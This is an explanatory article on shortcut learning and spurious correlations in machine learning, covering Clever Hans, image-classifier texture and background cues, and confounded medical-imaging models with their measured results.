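# Shortcut learning, underspecification and causal confusion in machine learning

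## What is shortcut learning, and where did the idea come from?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns a decision rule that its designers did not intend, and that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The rule, called a shortcut, relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but does not under the new conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a common heading for problems that researchers had been discussing separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

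In their smallest example, the researchers trained a plain three-layer network to tell stars from moons. Each training image showed one shape, with stars always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned the task and did well on new images made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned where the shapes appeared and nothing useful about what they looked like.

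Nothing went wrong in the training itself. The training data are pairs of an input $x$ (here an image) and a label $y$ ("star" or "moon"). A loss function $\ell$ gives each prediction a penalty, large when the prediction is wrong. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average penalty over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

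$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

This formula does not include shape. A rule based on position lowers the loss exactly as much as a rule based on shape, and the training images don't indicate which rule the designers intended.

The usual safeguard is to set aside a random part of the data and score the model on it after training. Statisticians call this test i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that its examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It detects when a model has merely memorized its training set. The images with the shapes moved are instead an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distributions of the training data and the data a model receives later.

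### Why the usual test cannot catch a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets, each inside the one before:

1. **All possible rules**, including useless ones. "Answer star whenever the image has a white pixel" fails at once, since moons have white pixels too.
2. **Rules that fit the training data.** Some of these fit only the training data, such as a table of memorized images.
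3. **Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test.** For stars and moons there are at least three: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, because the moons were smaller.
4. **The intended rule**, here the one that goes by shape, which keeps working when position or size changes.

Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test without being the intended one. A short argument shows why more testing of the same kind does not expose them. Take any two rules $f$ and $g$ and a distribution $P$. Their accuracies can differ only on inputs where they give different answers, so

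$$|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_P(g)| \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim P}[f(x) \neq g(x)].$$

In the star-and-moon data, the position rule and the shape rule never disagree, so the right-hand side is zero and both rules get the same score whether the test has ten images or ten million. Splitting the data at random arguably makes this worse, because it ensures that any coincidence in the training half also appears in the test half. If the coincidence has exceptions, the two scores can differ by at most the share of exceptions, and a gap of that size is easy to miss among ordinary errors.

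Testing a network on images where the rules disagree shows which one it uses. Moving the shapes reveals whether it relies on position, and varying their size would reveal whether it counts pixels, but someone has to suspect position or size first. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture or training procedure favors one rule over another that fits just as well. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken the position shortcut.

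### From Clever Hans to the copyright mark

The best-documented early case involves a horse. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, had trained his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and Hans appeared to add, read and tell the date. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Carl Stumpf and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran systematic tests from October 13 to November 29 of that year. (Popular accounts, such as Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, often put the investigation in 1907, which is when Pfungst's German book came out. An English edition, *Clever Hans (the horse of Mr. Von Osten)* (1911), followed.)

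The decisive test varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse read numbers from cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums knowing the answers. Tests with large blinders then showed that the horse needed to see the questioner. It was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was hidden. Pfungst eventually noticed that when the taps reached the expected number, the questioner gave a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the head, and the horse stopped.

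Before this, Hans had passed a seemingly demanding test by answering strangers' questions while von Osten was away. Many observers took that as proof that he understood the questions. But the strangers also knew the answers and moved their heads as von Osten did, so changing the questioner left the cue in place. A change of conditions exposes a shortcut only if it disrupts the cue that the shortcut relies on.

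Comparative psychologists call shortcut learning in animals "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colors of a maze's walls surprisingly well given their poor color vision. The apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. The story is thinly sourced, since it rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s that the person who told it confirmed by email in 2019.

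Machine learning has a founding anecdote about shortcut learning that is probably false. In the story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs held back from training but fails on new ones, because the tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days (or sunny days, in some versions) and the network had learned to tell the weather apart. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, still uses the story but labels it a legend. An online essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects versions going back to the early 1990s, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized the story. The versions disagree about the decade, the number of photographs, whose tanks they were and which cue the network used, and none traces back to a report of the experiment.

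Two real events may lie behind the tank story. In 1964 Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it went well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting from the audience at a Los Angeles meeting, in about the same period, that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone confirmed this. If Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's project, as the essay conjectures, he was probably wrong, since Kanal's group was already interested in filtering out absolute brightness beforehand.

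More solid measurements came later, in Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), which argued that some image collections built to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". In a game they called "Name That Dataset", the player had to say which of twelve collections then in use a picture came from. An ordinary classifier did better than chance, so the collections differed in recognizable ways. These differences also hurt performance. According to the summary in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a car classifier trained on the ImageNet collection dropped from 57% to 36% when tested on another collection, PASCAL. That is a serious loss, but some of what the classifier had learned did transfer. On their project page, Torralba and Efros lamented that hardly anyone was making such comparisons across datasets.

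A drop in accuracy does not reveal which cue a model relied on. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, identified one such cue by comparing two classifiers with excellent scores on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output among the input pixels, to make heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to the decision. For a picture of a horse, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

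Heatmaps can mislead, so the researchers' experiments with edited images are more convincing evidence. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the Fisher-vector model's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The tags were copyright marks on pictures from the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organizers of the PASCAL competition nor its participants noticed them for many years. The test images came from the same source and also had the tags.

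The deep network did not use the tag, but it used another shortcut. It recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had added to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. They missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only by clustering the heatmaps automatically.

### What makes a feature spurious?

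The cue behind a shortcut is usually called a spurious feature, and researchers agree much more on examples of spurious features than on a definition. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation is due to chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). Much more common criteria were whether a correlation generalizes to new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%), or would be used by a human (18%). A paper could be counted under more than one criterion.

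Researchers disagree about whether a spurious correlation must have exceptions. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. Their definition suits methods that learn from the exceptions, but it leaves out the star-and-moon data, where each position went with a single class. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. They seem right, because a cue without exceptions in training is the hardest kind to detect, and it would be odd for the definition to exclude it for having none.

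The causal definition also counts some useful correlations as spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so a forecaster could use it. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts a non-causal feature as spurious only if the classifier treats it as a mark of the class. By this definition, a meadow background could be spurious for one model and harmless for another. Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as a property of the data, and say that a model takes a shortcut when it relies on one.

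They call a correlation spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, however strong the link. The correlation may exist in the world, as when ducks spend their time near water, or it may come from how someone collected the data, as with the copyright marks. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* describes spurious correlations as features with "no semantic meaning", which is true of the copyright marks but not of the water near the ducks.

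If spurious features are defined by what designers intend, the data alone cannot determine which features are spurious. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to classify habitats, the pond would be the relevant feature and the duck the spurious one. Defining spurious features by whether they generalize does not avoid the problem, because no rule works under every conceivable distribution, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers seldom specify which distributions they mean. Workable definitions therefore refer to both intention and generalization. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but need not do so elsewhere. A core feature is one that the designers intend the model to use.

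### Waterbirds

Researchers most often illustrate this with an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds (the core feature) cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds (the spurious feature). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all others are labelled landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background.

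A group is the set of examples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report that there are 4,795 training images in total and give the size of the smallest group. The other sizes can be estimated from the 95% rule.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% |
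| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | about 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

Consider a model that ignores the bird and reads only the background. On an i.i.d. test it would be right 95% of the time, which looks respectable, while getting every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Worst-group accuracy makes the failure visible. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

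$$\text{acc}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \min_{g} \; \Pr_{(x,y) \sim P_g}[f(x) = y],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The background reader scores zero.

Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average hardly reflects the problem because the rare groups weigh so little in it. If the worst group was the smallest one, its 40% error rate lowered the average by about half a percentage point.

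To measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, the researchers built a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Calculating worst-group accuracy also requires a background label for every test image, which the researchers had because they chose the backgrounds themselves.

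## Which shortcuts do image classifiers take?

Researchers planted a cue in Waterbirds, but in ordinary photographs they have to suspect a particular cue before they can test for it. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and most of it concerns the object's texture or the scene around it.

### Texture against shape

A cat's outline filled with elephant skin still looks like a cat to nearly everyone, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified such a picture as an Indian elephant with 64% probability. The picture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, for which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the experiment had classified correctly, so each network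 could recognize both sources separately.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, under instructions that favored neither cue. The researchers then discarded every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. If $n_s$ of the remaining answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

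One likely reason is that local detail is nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline. The right class was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network.

The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting to make texture useless for classification. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn shape. Its top-guess accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then further on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%.

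### Removing one cue at a time

The texture result became standard textbook material, but later researchers have challenged it on several grounds. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the transferred textures also carry color and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

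Their own experiment weakens one cue instead of putting cues in conflict, and measures the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unedited images. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A smoothing filter that keeps edges weakens texture, and conversion to greyscale removes color. Twenty people and a dozen models classified versions of the same 800 images. The models in the table include a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches that exchange information, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions.

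| Accuracy kept after weakening | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. That conclusion relies on comparing how networks perform on images edited in different ways, but the edits were not equally strong. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depends heavily on texture could therefore still do well on the smoothed images.

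Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks faced the same edit. On local shape, the basic ResNet-50 is far behind people, but a better training recipe closes much of the gap without changing the architecture. CLIP nearly matches people. The pattern also varies by field. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more performance when the researchers suppressed texture.

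Some of the disagreement is due to different definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, whereas a single bottle's contour would be local shape in the later experiment. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies on small-scale structure more than people do.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original images are hard to recognize at all. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any class, they named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time. The shape-bias ratio does not reflect this difficulty, because a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

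Their replacement test uses 6,000 images from twenty classes, ten that people recognize by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognize by texture (such as brain coral). It presents each cue by itself and scores a model by how high the correct class ranks among its guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, consistently favored shape. However, the researchers selected classes with clear cues, so the balanced score shows that ResNet-50 can use shape when it is the only cue available, but not that the model would favor shape when the two cues conflict.

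Cue-conflict images measure which cue dominates when two disagree, but ordinary recognition may depend on the cues in different proportions, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out. The finding that the networks of 2018 mostly followed texture on stylized images still stands, and it matters for any use in which texture and shape conflict. The broader claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased has not held up. For large vision-language models, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt can partly shift the preference between shape and texture.

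### Cows on beaches

Backgrounds are easier to separate from objects than textures are. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the best-known example of a background shortcut, using three photographs of cows. A commercial image-tagging service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence. For one cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but not cow. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

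Three pictures don't establish much, but Beery and colleagues also measured the problem with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or heat. They trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the region, although the overall mix of species was similar.

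Cropping each image to a box around the animal removed most of the scenery and prevented about half of the errors. The error rate fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, still more than double the familiar rate. Background is probably not the whole explanation for this gap, because lighting and camera angle also change from site to site.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and combined them with other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine classes. A random guess would be right 11% of the time.

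| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The second row is a control, because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy fell 14 points on pasted images even when the new background suited the class, and only 6 more when the background was uninformative. For the network trained on nine classes, the same change from a suitable to an uninformative background lowered accuracy by 14 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training reduced dependence on the background. They tested two explanations, finer classes and more data, and found support for neither.

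Some backgrounds mislead networks more than the averages suggest. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. They also estimate that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the images. The estimate is probably too high because it counts images that a network classified correctly in the original but not after pasting, and the pasting itself must have caused some of those failures.

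### Recent models on the same kind of test

More accurate models in the 2020 experiments tended to handle changed backgrounds better, but the problem has persisted through several generations of architecture. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Placing cut-out objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When shown only the background, with the object painted out, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

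Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated, measuring relatedness by similarity in the classifiers' own internal representations. Accuracy fell steadily as the backgrounds became less related, by 9 to 19 points in total, and CLIP followed the same trend. The curve had a different shape when they measured relatedness by a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings instead. In one vision transformer, some errors occurred even though many individual patches still indicated the right object, and a simple re-ranking of the model's answers recovered up to 5.7 points.

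The effect of background varies widely across objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each combination with the same object on flat grey. Averaged over twenty classifiers, accuracy for airplanes fell by 51 points against buildings and by 4 against clouds. Accuracy for dogs hardly changed on any background. Li also used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find the most harmful way to assign backgrounds to objects, then tested it on the other half with new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments, so classifiers with different architectures share at least some weaknesses. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference.

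How much an image classifier relies on the background depends partly on how it was trained and how it chooses a label. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), Kuhn, Serra and colleagues trained image encoders with the same architecture on the same captioned images. The encoder that learned to predict a caption's representation from its image, and an image's representation from its caption, was more robust to background changes than two that learned to tell matching captions from mismatched ones. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that classifiers built from image generators were more sensitive to background changes in every condition tested. Such a classifier picks the label that best helps it reconstruct the image, and it adds up the error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

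### When is context legitimate evidence?

People use context too, and a classifier that ignored it would make avoidable mistakes. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from seals, with $o$ for the animal's appearance and $b$ for the background. If the two are independent within each class, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid o, b)}{P(\text{seal} \mid o, b)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{cow})}{P(o \mid \text{seal})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{cow})}{P(b \mid \text{seal})} \times \frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{seal})}.$$

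Suppose a photograph shows an animal on a beach. Cows and seals are equally common, the animal's appearance favors cow by 20 to 1, and beaches are 100 times as common behind seals as behind cows in the training photographs. The best answer is then "seal", at odds of 5 to 1, even though the animal looks like a cow. This is correct for photographs like those in the training set. On a coast where cattle graze on the beach as often as seals rest there, the beach favors neither animal, and the correct odds are 20 to 1 for cow.

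Context is legitimate evidence when its link with the label will hold wherever the model is used and the task permits its use. It is most valuable when the object is small or blurred. It becomes a shortcut when the link can break and the model keeps relying on it anyway. For instance, a survey meant to detect a species moving into new habitat would tend to miss those sightings if its classifier counted habitat as evidence against the species. Xiao and colleagues found that training on images with randomized backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 percentage points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background had been helpful.

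Comparing networks with people gives a rough idea of how much weight a classifier should give to context. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), people outperformed the networks of the time when only the object was visible, but did worse than them when only the background was. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), which measured human use of context in ten experiments, also reports that leading networks made mistakes when the context did not fit the object. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) cautions that a completely fair comparison between people and networks is nearly impossible, since people have decades of visual experience.

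### A single pixel

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) created a shortcut that, unlike texture or scenery, has nothing to do with the object. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each class, they chose one pixel position and one extreme color, and set that pixel to that color in every training image of the class. They wanted to let people publish images that would be useless for training a network without permission.

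A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, normally reached 94.0% accuracy on unaltered test images, but only 15.6% after training on the marked images. Guessing would give 10%. To confirm that the pixel was responsible, Wu and colleagues moved the marks onto images of other classes, and the network predicted the mark's original class 72% of the time. Vision transformers were also affected, and one fell from 87.5% to 18.2%.

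A network trained on clean images classified 99.5% of the marked ones correctly, so the marked images still contained the information needed to recognize the objects. Pretraining on clean images did not help either, because further training on the marked set led to the same failure.

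## How do shortcuts mislead medical AI?

A medical image often reveals which hospital it came from, and the share of patients with a given disease varies between hospitals. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this can inflate a test score. The researchers trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

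The researchers scored the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
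|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored very well on the pooled test, but on either hospital's X-rays alone, it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital. Its pooled score was higher because the pooled test also compares patients across hospitals, and the network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia, which is much more common among Mount Sinai patients.

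A baseline that ignored the images altogether shows how much this knowledge is worth. It ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate and reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of other X-rays that come from the NIH. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

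Here $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.80, which gives 0.86.

The networks could easily have used the same information. One that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers that technicians place in the image to show left and right helped, but most regions of an image alone were enough to identify the hospital.

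To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The fall is less certain than the rise, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

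The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could always tell which of the two an X-ray came from. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the source perfectly predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of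 Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, and the original model still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Heatmaps suggested that the network used the left-right markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches changed the odds as much.

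DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at an outside hospital, which is the usual advice, can miss a shortcut. Networks can recognize a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at new hospitals too. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, using it raises the model's score at both. Similarly, Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, passed his test with strangers because they gave the same unintended cues as his owner.

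Better data collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

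Networks can detect disease in chest X-rays fairly well without seeing the lungs, because the rest of the image contains many other cues. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained and tested networks on chest X-rays with a box covering the lungs. The lowest AUC among five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. Some of the networks' performance may be legitimate, because conditions such as fluid around the lungs can show outside the box. But networks trained on whole images also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, which is hard to explain without shortcuts. The same experiment on eye photographs was more reassuring, because networks for detecting glaucoma performed close to chance without the optic disc, which doctors use to diagnose it.

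### Traces of treatment

Some cues exist because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss patients who don't have one. A diagnosis would be most useful for those patients.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network's AUC for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap suggests that the network relied on the drains, but larger collapses are probably both easier to see and more likely to get a drain. Editing a drain into or out of the same X-ray would show whether the drain itself affects the network's prediction.

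Pedersen and colleagues looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, by training simple classifiers on the output of successive layers of its image encoder. The gap was much smaller here, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still see signs of a shortcut because the classifiers became confident only in the late layers, where planted local cues had taken effect in earlier experiments. This pattern is consistent with reliance on drains, but confidence also rose late for collapsed lungs without drains, so it may reflect the disease itself. The drain labels are also doubtful, because three of the five X-rays that the researchers inspected contained an unlabelled drain.

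### Past decisions about care

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule described the data correctly. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

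The model had learned patients' risk of death under the care they used to receive, but the hospital needed to know their risk if it did not admit them. Testing on held-out patients, or at another hospital that also sent asthma patients to intensive care, would not reveal the difference. The correlation would break only when doctors started acting on the model's predictions.

People noticed the asthma rule because the method that learned it produced readable rules. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that pattern, but they could not tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma directly.

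Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read and edit. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on data from 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw the asthma curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it. A readable model shows such patterns, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognize which ones are dangerous.

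### Can a model infer race, and does it use it?

A patient's demographics can become a shortcut if they correlate closely enough with the disease. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) selected chest X-rays so that the patient's sex predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs in 95% of training images. Standard training gave an AUC of 0.79 on the original test set and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers reversed the correlation. Showing the rare combinations more often during training raised the AUC under the reversed correlation to 0.84. Real correlations with sex are rarely this strong, so the experiment shows only that a network can take such a shortcut.

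Race has caused more concern, because networks trained to identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray can do so with high accuracy, while radiologists cannot. But a network trained to diagnose disease does not necessarily use race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a diagnostic network, froze it, and then trained a new output layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for race was 0.639 on X-rays from the same hospital and 0.623 on an outside set, so the features contained some racial information, but not much. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC on the outside set to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis.

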